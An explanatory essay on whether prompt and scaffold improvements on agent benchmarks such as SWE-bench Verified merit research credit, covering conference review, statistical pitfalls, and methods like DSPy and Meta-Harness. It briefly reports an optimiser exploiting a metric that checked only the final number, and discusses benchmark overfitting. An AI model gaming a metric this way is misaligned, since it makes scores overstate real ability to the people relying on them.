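# Do scaffolding gains on agent benchmarks count as research? How machine learning has judged prompt-engineering work

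## What scaffolds and prompts are, and what conference review decides

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and returns text. A scaffold is the code around the model that supplies instructions, offers tools, records the work so far, retries after a failure and applies a stopping rule. Many authors call it a harness. Researchers have published many papers that raise a model's score on a standard test, or benchmark, by changing only the scaffold or the wording of the instructions, leaving the model itself unchanged. Machine-learning researchers disagree over whether this work deserves a place at their leading conferences. Critics dismiss a system as an "LLM wrapper" (LLM stands for "large language model") when they think it adds little to the model it calls.

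A prompt is the instructions and examples given to a model. Prompt engineering means changing the prompt, without changing the model, to get better output. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together on a task over several steps. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and reserves the word for closed-loop systems, which act, observe the result and choose their next action based on it. This excludes a single question to a chatbot and a script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

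### One bug, step by step

In an invented example, users of an open-source Python calendar library report that it crashes when they ask for the date one year after 29 February. A developer gives the report to an agent.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from a standing instruction (fix the bug described below, one command at a time), a list of the available commands and the text of the bug report. The model replies with a few lines of text ending in a command to search the code for the function that adds years. The model has no access to the files and cannot run anything, so the scaffold picks the command out of the reply, runs it on a copy of the library and captures the output, say three file names with line numbers. It then adds that output to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back, because the model keeps nothing between calls.

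On the second call the model returns a command to open one of those files. By the fifth it may return an edit, and on the sixth a short test that has the code compute the date one year after 29 February 2024. The scaffold runs the test, which fails with a new error message. The scaffold sends the message back to the model, which returns another edit, and this time the test passes. The model then returns a command that means "finished". The scaffold stops and saves the changes as a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and which to remove.

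*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind a widely used scaffold for this kind of work, divides the job in much the same way, into finding the lines at fault, editing them and testing the result. The scaffold alternates between calling the model and running a command, a cycle known as the agent loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats this loop as central to all of them. Deciding when to stop is a separate design problem. In OpenHands, one of the systems in that study, a language model can judge each finished run and either accept it or send the agent back to work. Hermes, another of the systems, can prevent the agent from exiting until a check is done.

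### What a scaffold's author can change

Somebody designed everything in the calendar example except the model's replies, including the wording of the standing instruction and the tools. According to Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI, the SWE-agent scaffold has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing command that checks the code for errors, and its own search tool. The related scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers only the ordinary command line, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026), a short comparison of scaffolds.

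An author can also restrict the order of work. RepairAgent, in the same comparison, makes different tools available at different stages of a repair. Agentless restricts the order further by replacing the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. It is barely an agent by the definition that Guo and colleagues use, yet it has competed with agents on the same benchmarks.

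The record of a long run can grow longer than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold's author has to decide what to keep, what to summarise and what to store in a file for later. The author also sets how many times the agent may retry after a failure. Some scaffolds produce several complete patches for the same bug and choose one to submit, which costs more but tends to raise the score.

Prompts and scaffolds change what text goes into a model and what happens to the text that comes out, without changing the numbers inside the network as training does. Researchers call it elicitation when better prompts or tools bring out an ability that a model already had. The term may not cover every case, since a model that can run its own tests is doing something that no prompt alone would let it do. The line between scaffold and model also shifts over time, because developers increasingly train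 planning, tool use and error recovery into the models themselves, as Guo and colleagues describe.

### How a benchmark score comes about

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub, which hosts much open-source software. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects. Human annotators checked the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Brand and Denain explain that for each task, the agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' fix or the tests that came with it.

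The agent produces a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed because of the bug and should now pass; the other passed before and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. A patch that passes both groups counts as a success. For a model M and a scaffold H,

score(M, H) = (tasks whose patch passes every test) ÷ 500,

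so each bug is worth 0.2 percentage points. The tests are a decent stand-in for a correct repair but no more than that. A patch can pass them and still introduce a fault that they do not cover, and Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are themselves defective.

That formula needs both M and H. A model with no scaffold cannot open a file, so it has no score on this benchmark, and even a bare command line is a scaffold that somebody chose. A run can also fail because the model and scaffold work badly together. In their own tests, Brand and Denain found that some models were often unable to call the tools provided, and each such run counted as a failure, even if the model might otherwise have fixed the bug. They add that developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than others.

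A scaffolding gain is the difference between two such scores with the model held fixed:

gain(M) = score(M, H₂) − score(M, H₁).

The gain from a scaffold can reach ten points or more. It carries the label M because it may differ from model to model. H₂ may help a weak model a great deal and a strong one hardly at all, or the reverse. Statisticians call this an interaction, and when there is one, nobody can split a score into separate model and scaffold contributions that simply add up.

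### How the conferences decide

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most prestigious work at conferences, and the top three are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.5%) in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 (about 27%) in 2026. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances for its 2026 meeting. That is 27.4% of all submissions, but 39% of those that received a decision, because authors withdrew more than 5,000.

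Organisers reject some papers before full review, for example for breaking the rules on length or anonymity. This is called desk rejection. At NeurIPS the rest go to reviewers, and authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. Each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and writes a summary judgement. A senior area chair compares decisions across about ten area chairs, and the program chairs settle the hard cases. ICML uses nearly the same form, with "soundness" and "presentation" in place of quality and clarity, while ICLR asks its reviewers whether a paper brings value and new knowledge.

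NeurIPS authors also choose a contribution type when they submit, which guides how reviewers apply the criteria. The 2026 options are general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. There is no separate type for scaffolds, so authors would submit a typical scaffold paper as general or use-inspired.

Authors can respond to reviews before the decision. This stage matters for scaffold papers because a common complaint about new methods is a missing baseline, meaning a simpler or older method that the new one should beat. The NeurIPS handbook gives a missing critical baseline as an example of a core problem that an area chair should raise with authors. At NeurIPS, authors may report new results in their reply but may not revise the paper, whereas ICLR lets them revise it.

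One decision tells an outsider less about a paper than the layers of review suggest. The 2025 program chairs of NeurIPS acknowledged noise in the process. Submissions had more than doubled since 2020, many area chairs were new, and even experienced reviewers could lack the expertise to judge papers on fast-growing topics such as language models. The chairs often sided with area chairs who argued for a paper that reviewers disliked, and they rejected some papers with high scores after area chairs found serious faults late on.

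Acceptance brings a place on the programme and a publication that other researchers recognise. Employers notice too, as when Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* calls the department's result "a major research milestone". Under the rules for ICLR's 2027 meeting, an accepted paper at a listed conference or journal also qualifies its author to review, and a researcher may put their name to only one submission whose authors all lack such a paper. People with accepted papers therefore get more chances to submit and can help judge later submissions. A rejected paper can still circulate, because all three conferences let authors post their work online before the decision, and a rejected scaffold may find thousands of users.

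Much of this process is public on OpenReview, the website the conferences use to run it. ICLR publishes the most. Once it announces decisions, due on 9 December 2026 for the 2027 meeting, anyone can read every submission and its reviews, including those that were rejected or withdrawn. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. ICLR is therefore the main source of evidence on why reviewers reject scaffold papers. Even a public score may not reflect the reviewer's opinion, since the NeurIPS chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private.

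### Four questions inside one decision

Suppose a paper adds one rule to an existing scaffold: the agent may not stop until it has written a test that fails before its edit and passes after it. With the same model, the score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 60% to 64%, which means the agent fixes 20 more bugs. Reviewers have to give one recommendation, but people arguing about scaffolding work tend to confuse four separate things that reviewers might be judging.

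One question is whether the gain is real. A model can return different text each time it runs, and 500 bugs is not a large sample. If the two scores came from separate random samples of 500 bugs, the standard error of the difference between them would be about three points, so a four-point gain could easily be luck. Running both versions on the same bugs makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how often the two versions disagree. Repeating the runs also helps.

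Even if the gain holds up, the new rule may not have caused it. An agent that has to write a test also makes more calls to the model, and the old scaffold might have done as well with the same number of calls. A baseline that gives the old scaffold an equal budget would settle that. If the paper changed the instructions at the same time, it also needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributed.

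A rule can cause a real gain without giving other researchers anything they can use. It may work only because of a quirk in how these twelve projects write their tests, or only with this one model. Brand and Denain warn that scaffolds tuned to SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to practical programming. To learn something general from the result, researchers need evidence from other tasks and other models and some explanation of why the rule works, none of which a higher score on the same benchmark provides.

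Whether the paper belongs at a given conference is a separate judgement. A dependable tool with no wider lesson might suit a software-engineering venue, or might need only a public code release and no paper. NeurIPS has separate tracks for its main programme, for evaluations and datasets, and for position papers, and authors cannot switch tracks after submitting. A careful study might find that the four-point gain disappears when the old scaffold gets an equal budget. That would show that the new scaffold did not cause the gain, but the study could still go to the main track as a negative result.

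## The case against research credit for scaffolding gains

Critics of scaffolding papers usually accept that the score went up but doubt that anyone learned much from it. They give five main reasons. Some of the best statements of these reasons come from essays about language models in general. Others come from people who disagree with the critics, such as Holtzman and Tan (2025), whose *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* answers six common arguments for dismissing work on prompts.

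### The ability was already in the model

A scaffold does not change the model's weights, so the model could in some sense already do whatever the agent can do with the scaffold. The author contributed effort by reading failed runs, rewording instructions and adjusting the number of retries until the score rose. This work takes skill, but it is routine engineering. The sceptic concludes that the model's developers deserve credit for the ability and the author deserves credit for the tuning, but that neither is a new method. Calling a system an "LLM wrapper" makes much the same point.

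Part of this argument is empirical, because researchers can measure how much the scaffold matters compared with the model. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models with two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. They also gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires, estimated each model's abilities from the answers, and fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Of the variance this statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the combination of domain and breadth of task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

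As an extreme form of help, the same researchers gave the agent steps from an earlier run before it began. One or two steps from a successful run improved results in procedural work such as building a machine-learning predictor, but in identifying unknown compounds or planning a chemical synthesis, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that progress will require changes to the models "rather than further scaffold engineering".

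The 1.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a factor's share of variance depends on how widely each factor varies. Both scaffolds were simple loops of model calls and tool calls, whereas the models ranged from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80%, and a better scaffold adds ten points to each. The scaffold then accounts for 4% of the variance among the six scores. If the models had scored 55%, 60% and 65%, the same ten points would account for 60%. The study shows that swapping one simple loop for another made little difference on these tasks, but it did not test a more elaborate scaffold.

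Defenders reply that finding out how to use a hidden ability can be a discovery. Holtzman and Tan cite the instruction "let's think step by step", which raised scores on mathematics questions without any training and later influenced how developers train models to reason. Whether such a finding counts as a method depends on what the field values, which variance figures don't measure.

### A result about one model

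A company that offers a model only over the internet can change or withdraw it at any time. Other researchers, who have no copy, then cannot repeat an experiment that reported a gain with that model, and a result that nobody can check adds little to what the field knows. *The Refutability Gap* (2026), a critique of research on reasoning by language models, blames continuous model updates for a lack of reproducibility. It also criticizes papers for omitting transcripts of what people typed to the model, which hides how much of a result came from the people.

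An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would let others repeat the experiment, but it would not show that the gain carries over to a different model. A scaffold may work by compensating for one model's weakness, such as stopping too early, and a model without that weakness would gain nothing. *The Humanoid Lesson* (Davis, 2026) argues more generally that whenever researchers build a system to make up for a weakness in language models, the next generation of models does not need it, an instance of the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power outlast hand-built ones.

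The direct reply is to test the scaffold on more models, including open-weight ones. Holtzman and Tan consider this useful because it separates lasting effects from quirks of one model. They say that several prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, have worked across model families once the models are large enough.

Both parts of this argument can be tested. Another team can try to repeat the result a year later, and it can try the scaffold on models the author never used. If the scaffold failed on those models, the result would still be true of the original model, but it would not be useful for long.

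### No theory of when it works

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was early to raise this worry, in a 2022 essay for Communications of the ACM, *AI as (an Ersatz) Natural Science?* Researchers had recently found that GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better when the prompt contained what he called "seemingly magical incantations", above all "Let's think step by step". He wrote that it was almost as if researchers were trying to decipher the behaviour of alien organisms.

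The essay contrasts this with engineering, where people design a system for a purpose and try to guarantee that it serves that purpose. No civil engineer, it says, would be delighted to find that a bridge built to withstand a hurricane also levitates on alternate Saturdays. Researchers who study large trained models observe what the models seem able to do, run a few ablations and settle for a rough sense of which practices work. The essay cites a 2003 lecture in which Turing Award winner Leslie Lamport warned that a future of computing based on biology instead of logic would bring "homeopathy and faith healing".

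A sceptic can argue that other researchers can rely on a method only if somebody can say under what conditions it works. Someone who devises a new prompt or stopping rule typically knows that it worked on the tasks they tried, but can at best guess why. Many studies have found that small changes of wording that look meaningless to a person can drastically change a model's output, so even a close copy of a successful prompt may fail. On this view, a paper reporting a scaffolding gain contains an observation that nobody yet knows how to use.

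Kambhampati does not go that far. He expects part of AI to become a kind of natural science, like biology, which does not rely on proofs. He also expects researchers to need new standards for judging papers. A colleague of his used to rate papers by their ratio of theorems to definitions, but that measure doesn't work for papers that have neither. Kambhampati's essay is concerned with large trained models, and prompts are only one example. A later opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, *Prompting Considered Harmful*, comes closer to attacking prompting directly. It describes prompting as a test and debugging interface for engineers that became the standard way for everyone to use language models. Its objection, however, is that prompting is a poor user interface, which does not rule out prompting as a good experimental instrument.

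Holtzman and Tan answer the demand for theory with the example of plant breeders, who developed systematic ways of producing the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genetics. They add that a claim such as "this sentence raises accuracy on mathematics benchmarks" can turn out to be false, so researchers can test it without a theory.

This argument is only partly empirical. An author who claims to understand a scaffold could predict which tasks it should help with and which it should not, and another team could test those predictions. If they failed, the sceptic would have a strong point about that paper. But no experiment can decide whether a conference should publish a reliable effect that nobody can explain.

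### A score that trial and error can raise

An author who tries twenty versions of a prompt and reports the best one will probably report a gain even if all twenty are equally good. Suppose each version would fix 60% of bugs in the long run, and the author tests each on 500 bugs. The standard error of one score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

The best of n equally good versions will score, on average, about

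60 + 2.2 × e(n),

where e(n) is the average largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of five versions would therefore score about 62.5%, the best of twenty about 64%, and the best of a hundred about 65.5%. With twenty tries, luck alone could produce a four-point gain.

Luck plays a smaller part than that when every version runs on the same 500 bugs, but over months of work an author can fit a scaffold to the peculiarities of those bugs. That part of the gain will persist in repeat runs but disappear on new bugs. Because of both problems, the sceptic says, a higher score is weak evidence that the author has learned anything about language models or agents.

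Kosch and Feger, in *Prompt-Hacking* (2025), compare prompt-hacking to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their variables, data and tests until a result reaches statistical significance. They call it "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. They are writing about the use of language models to analyse research data, so the comparison applies to benchmark papers only by analogy. In both cases, though, the reader sees the version that worked and not the ones that failed. *The Refutability Gap* makes the same complaint about research on reasoning, where leaving out failed attempts may make models look more capable than they are. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them in general fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

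Authors can avoid much of this by choosing a prompt on one set of tasks, reporting its score on an unused set, and stating how many versions they tried. Holtzman and Tan add that a better result from a better prompt shows a real capability of the model and prompt together. They compare this to measuring a program's speed on particular hardware. Their point answers critics who think prompts get in the way of measuring the model, but the better result could still be due to luck, so the prompt also needs testing on fresh tasks.

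This is the easiest of the five arguments to test, because anyone with the scaffold and a new set of bugs can measure how much of the gain remains.

### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

Changing a prompt or a retry rule requires no training run, so one person with access to a model can produce several papers in the time a larger project takes to produce one. Each paper needs as many reviewers as any other, and reviewing minor prompt variations leaves those reviewers less time for other work. The sceptic concludes that conferences should set a higher bar for such papers or send them elsewhere.

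The clearest recent evidence of the strain comes from arXiv, where researchers in many fields post papers, often before peer review. On 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a temporary measure while arXiv decides what to expect of authors who use AI tools. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets.

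Gault (2026), reporting on the change for the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the outlet that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, people who submitted good papers could wait days or weeks.

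The notice concerns thin papers in general, not prompting papers, and the limit applies to every subject on the site. arXiv moderators also review papers less thoroughly than conference reviewers do. The episode therefore supports the premise that expert attention is scarce and that papers that take little effort to write can exhaust it, but not the premise that scaffold papers are the ones doing so. A conference could test the second premise by sorting its submissions by kind and comparing how much reviewing each kind used and how many papers of each kind proved worthwhile.

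Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that it limits the scientific record to what moderators have time for, rather than letting it reflect how much science is being done. A cheap experiment can be a good one, and Holtzman and Tan consider low cost an advantage because it lets researchers try more ideas. A per-author limit also protects reviewers without singling out a topic.

### The same complaints against papers that train models

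Conferences regularly accept papers that train models, and much of the sceptics' case would also count against those papers. The demand for theory is the clearest example, since Kambhampati was writing about large trained models. A researcher who changes a network's design or training data mixture often cannot say in advance where the change will help. A reviewer who rejects a scaffold for lack of theory but accepts an unexplained training trick needs another reason for treating them differently.

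Trial and error is just as common in training. Holtzman and Tan note that people made similar complaints about feature engineering, which means choosing by hand what information a machine-learning system receives, and about hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning speed. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2025) examined language-model research in general, including whether papers used statistical tests and could be reproduced. It found more papers claiming reasoning abilities without human evaluation, and that conference checklists curb some of the problems it studied. Prompting does make the selection problem worse in one respect, because trying another prompt usually takes much less compute than another training run. Training carries a different risk, which is that benchmark answers can end up in the training data.

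Reproducibility depends mostly on what a team releases. A team that trains a model and publishes its weights, code and data gives others far more to check than a team that wraps a scaffold around a closed model. But a training paper has the same weakness as a scaffold paper if it uses private data or relies on a closed model to write its examples or grade its results. Scaffold work isn't always cheaper either, since fine-tuning a small model can cost less than running an elaborate agent through a benchmark many times. AI tools can help write up both kinds of work.

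The claim that the ability was already in the model is more specific to prompts and scaffolds. Someone who trains a network changes it and can say that the new network does something the old one could not. Holtzman and Tan think that the field's respect for training confuses prestige with scientific value. The distinction is also one of degree, because most researchers who train a language model today start from one that somebody else has already trained, so they too inherit most of the ability they report. Still, they can usually point to a change in the model itself, whereas someone who builds a scaffold has to show that the change around the model taught other researchers something they can use.

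## The case for treating prompts and scaffolds as research

Hardly anyone uses a language model by itself. Even a chat window adds a system prompt and the conversation history, and a coding agent adds much more. Defenders of scaffolding work think researchers who study only models leave out much of what people rely on. They also point to what prompts have revealed about models, the value of simple methods, and programs that now design scaffolds automatically.

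### Systems as an object of study

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. It defined a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other tools, and observed that more and more of the best results came from such systems. Google's AlphaCode 2, for example, generated up to a million candidate programs for a single contest problem, then filtered and scored them.

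In the essay's hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. Drawing many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Some jobs are also hard to do through training. A model's knowledge stops when its training does, so something else has to look up recent facts. If a company wants answers based only on the files that a particular employee may open, software outside the model has to enforce that. Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain the best approach even as models improved, and complained that the design of such systems had received far less research than training.

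Other parts of computer science already give credit for improvements that leave the underlying hardware unchanged. When a database researcher finds a faster way to plan a query, the credit goes to the researcher, not to the company that made the processor. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, by Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models. It proposes that developers declare the workflow they want and leave scheduling to separate software, much as a database user asks for certain records without specifying how to fetch them.

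The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held its first Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS) in San Jose in May 2026. The *CAIS 2026 Program* lists 63 peer-reviewed papers and 46 demonstrations. Two of the three program chairs, Omar Khattab and Heather Miller, had helped write the 2024 essay. Guo and colleagues go further than the essay, arguing that an agent's performance is a property of the model and scaffold together, so studying either alone would miss part of it. Studying systems may also help with forecasting. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that communities spreading compound-system innovations could give early signs of what frontier models will later do.

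All this is a good case for studying systems, but a weaker one for any particular paper. Someone who adjusts the settings of one database until it runs faster on one benchmark has not obviously contributed to database research. The new conference, ACM CAIS, makes a similar distinction. Its *Review Instructions* call practical impact "a first-class contribution" and tell reviewers not to mark down an industry report for lacking novelty if it offers concrete lessons. But their advice on judging new frameworks includes the phrase "Not just 'we built a wrapper,'" and they also ask for principled composition instead of arbitrary complexity, and for ablations where possible.

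Two of the essay's own examples, AlphaCode 2 and the geometry system AlphaGeometry, are not pure scaffolding gains because both used models that Google had fine-tuned for the job. In another example, Google's Gemini scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a method that samples 32 answers, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a simpler prompt. Gemini scored only 83.7% with that simpler prompt, so the choice of method determined which model appeared to be ahead. That is a reason to study such methods, but not necessarily to credit the people who devised this one.

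### Prompts as experimental instruments

Holtzman and Tan defend prompting by arguing that if nobody designed a language model's abilities directly, researchers have to discover them, and the natural way to do so is to vary the input and observe the output. They call this "prompt science". They use "prompt engineering" only to mean searching for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, without trying to learn why it works.

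Bubeck and colleagues (2023) explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported many apparent new abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. McCoy and colleagues (2024) then systematically varied tasks such as shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They found that the model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one, and did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. This suggests that the model had learned from familiar examples without fully learning the rule.

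Prompting experiments let researchers study a model without looking inside the network. They can put nearly the same question to the same model repeatedly, changing one thing each time, which psychologists cannot do with a person who remembers the last attempt. These experiments are good at showing what a model can do. Holtzman and Tan see them as a complement to interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings and is good at showing how the model does it. Even a model's sensitivity to small changes in a prompt is useful. If moving a comma changes the answer, the comma probably carried information in the training data that a human reader would overlook.

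The cipher study, though, deserves credit for what it found. Its prompts were ordinary requests to encode or decode a message, and the results would have been just as interesting if every score had gone down. By Holtzman and Tan's own definitions, a paper that reports only a better score from a better prompt is prompt engineering, and their argument doesn't justify it.

The same gain could still be evidence for a claim about the model. In the earlier example, a rule makes an agent write a test before it may stop. A researcher might suspect that the model fails mainly because it stops too early. If so, the rule should help most on bugs where the agent used to stop after one edit, and hardly at all where it already tested its work. If the results matched that prediction, readers would learn something about the model, and the scaffold would be the experimental apparatus. Sometimes the apparatus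 is also useful in itself, as with chain-of-thought prompting, which revealed an ability and gave people a way to use it.

### Simple methods

Holtzman and Tan notice that people dismiss prompting for two opposite reasons. Some consider it trivial because it involves only writing text and reading the output, and others consider it too laborious to be a proper research method. Neither complaint has much to do with what anyone learned. Another team can easily repeat a one-sentence instruction, try it on a different model and combine it with other methods. If the instruction raises a score, few other changes could have caused the rise. The computer-vision researcher Michael Black has made a similar case against judging novelty by complexity.

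Medprompt, one of the systems in Zaharia and colleagues' essay, shows that a method can be informative without training a model. It answered medical questions with an unmodified GPT-4 by finding similar solved questions, adding examples of reasoning that GPT-4 had written, and combining up to 11 answers. It outperformed models specialised for medicine, such as Google's Med-PaLM. That result is useful to anyone about to spend heavily on training a medical model, even if Medprompt took little work to build. But the specialised models used simpler prompts, so the comparison does not show that their training was useless.

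This argument has limits. A short prompt may still have done well by luck if it was picked from many attempts. And if difficulty doesn't measure knowledge, an elaborate scaffold doesn't deserve credit just because it took six months to build.

### Optimising prompts against a metric

DSPy automates much of the trial and error in writing prompts. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compare writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand. A developer describes what each step should do, and the software works out the prompt by optimisation. For school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark, the process goes roughly as follows.

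1. The developer writes a signature, such as "question -> answer", which names the input and output but gives no detailed instructions.
2. The developer picks a module, a reusable prompting technique. The chain-of-thought module adds a field for reasoning before the answer.
3. The developer supplies some training questions with their final answers, and a metric. Here there were 200 questions, and the metric checked whether the last number in the output was right.
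4. An optimiser runs the program on the training questions. It discards the runs that fail the metric and keeps full records of the successful ones, including the model's reasoning, as candidate examples for the prompt.
5. The optimiser tries different selections of those examples on 300 separate development questions and keeps the selection that scores best.

The developer can then use the improved program to generate better examples for another round, or run several versions and take a majority vote. Khattab and colleagues report that the process usually takes minutes or tens of minutes. On the development questions, GPT-3.5 with the chain-of-thought module scored 50.0% before optimisation, 80.3% after it, and 78.6% with reasoning examples written by people. On about 1,300 fresh test questions, it scored 72.9% with the automatic examples and 72.4% with the human ones. Adding a majority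 vote to the automatic version raised its score to 81.6%.

The fall from 80.3% to 72.9% may reflect harder test questions rather than the selection effect that sceptics worry about. The version with human examples fell by almost as much, and it had not gone through the same search for the best selection.

DSPy's optimiser also produced a prompting technique that was not in the original program. One program had a field for the answer but none for reasoning. After two rounds of optimisation, the examples in its prompt showed reasoning inside the answer field, which the metric accepted because it checked only the final number. The test score rose from 25.2% to 61.7%.

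Holtzman and Tan regard DSPy as prompting under another name, because its slogan promises "programming—not prompting" while its optimisers mostly choose what goes into a prompt. Developers clearly find it useful, and Woods (2026), in *Solving AI's 'Last Mile' Problem with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Omar Khattab*, puts its downloads at more than 55 million. A stronger reason to count it as research is that another team can run the same optimiser on a different task or model, which they could not do with one person's talent for wording instructions.

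### Searching over scaffolds written as code

DSPy mostly leaves the structure of the program to the developer. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a model design the structure as well. Their method, Meta Agent Search, treats each agent as a short piece of Python code that takes in a task and returns a response. It starts with an archive of agents that people designed. A "meta agent", here GPT-4, reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code for it, and then reviews the design twice to check that it is new. The software scores the new agent on validation questions, giving the meta agent up to five chances to fix code that crashes, and adds the agent and its score to the archive. This cycle then repeats.

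After 30 cycles on multilingual mathematics questions, the best agent scored 53.4% using GPT-3.5, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The leads on general knowledge and graduate-level science were only three or four points, with overlapping margins of error. An agent found on the multilingual questions also scored 69.5% on GSM8K, where the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%.

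Hu and colleagues also took three agents found with GPT-3.5 and tested them with other models on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. With Claude Sonnet, one scored 48.3%, clearly ahead of the best hand-designed agent at 39.3%, but the other two did no better than the hand-designed one. The agent that did best with Sonnet used simpler feedback than the one that did best with GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needs a more complex procedure because it is worse at judging and refining answers. That would be a finding about models, of the kind Holtzman and Tan want from prompts. But the evidence is weak, because all three agents scored between 12.7% and 13.7% with GPT-3.5, which is too close to rank them.

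*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) later tested whether the search benefits from showing the meta agent its earlier designs. Over four benchmarks and three runs, the average test score was 52.2% when the meta agent saw every earlier design, as in Hu and colleagues' method, 55.9% when it saw only the seven starting agents, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best agents so far. The best starting agent averaged 49.0%. Automatic design did help, but using the growing archive, which Hu and colleagues had presented as central, produced worse results than ignoring earlier discoveries. The designed agents became cheaper per correct answer than the starting ones on only two benchmarks, and only after about 15,000 questions.

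### Meta-Harness

More recent methods give the search program much more to work with. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, to propose new scaffolds. Every earlier scaffold has a folder holding its code, its scores and detailed logs of what happened when it ran. The coding agent searches these folders, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The software then checks that they run, scores them on a set of search tasks and stores the results. In formal terms, the aim is to find

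H* = arg max over H of score(M, H),

with the model M fixed. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

On three text-classification datasets, the scaffold it found averaged 48.6% on test questions with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a strong hand-designed scaffold. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input as ACE did. Most of the gain came from one dataset, on identifying the criminal charges in a legal case, where the score rose from 29% to 45%. On another, on predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, ACE scored two points higher. On nine datasets not used in the search, the new scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

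Lee and colleagues searched for a way to look up solved problems that would help models with olympiad-level mathematics. The method they found raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, while a standard keyword search raised it by 3.4. They call all five models "held-out", but they had used one of them to choose the scaffold.

The weakest evidence comes from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built scaffolds the search started from. The gap amounts to one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks because, they say, a separate test set would have left too few to search on. They checked the code for task-specific answers, which could catch copied answers but not subtler fitting to the benchmark.

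Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used Meta-Harness to study what kind of improvement such a search produces. They ran each task many times and counted the tasks the agent solved at least once. On the legal dataset, the search raised the single-attempt score of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points. When they counted tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, the gain shrank to three points. The original scaffold already solved most of the same cases occasionally, so the search had mainly made those successes more reliable.

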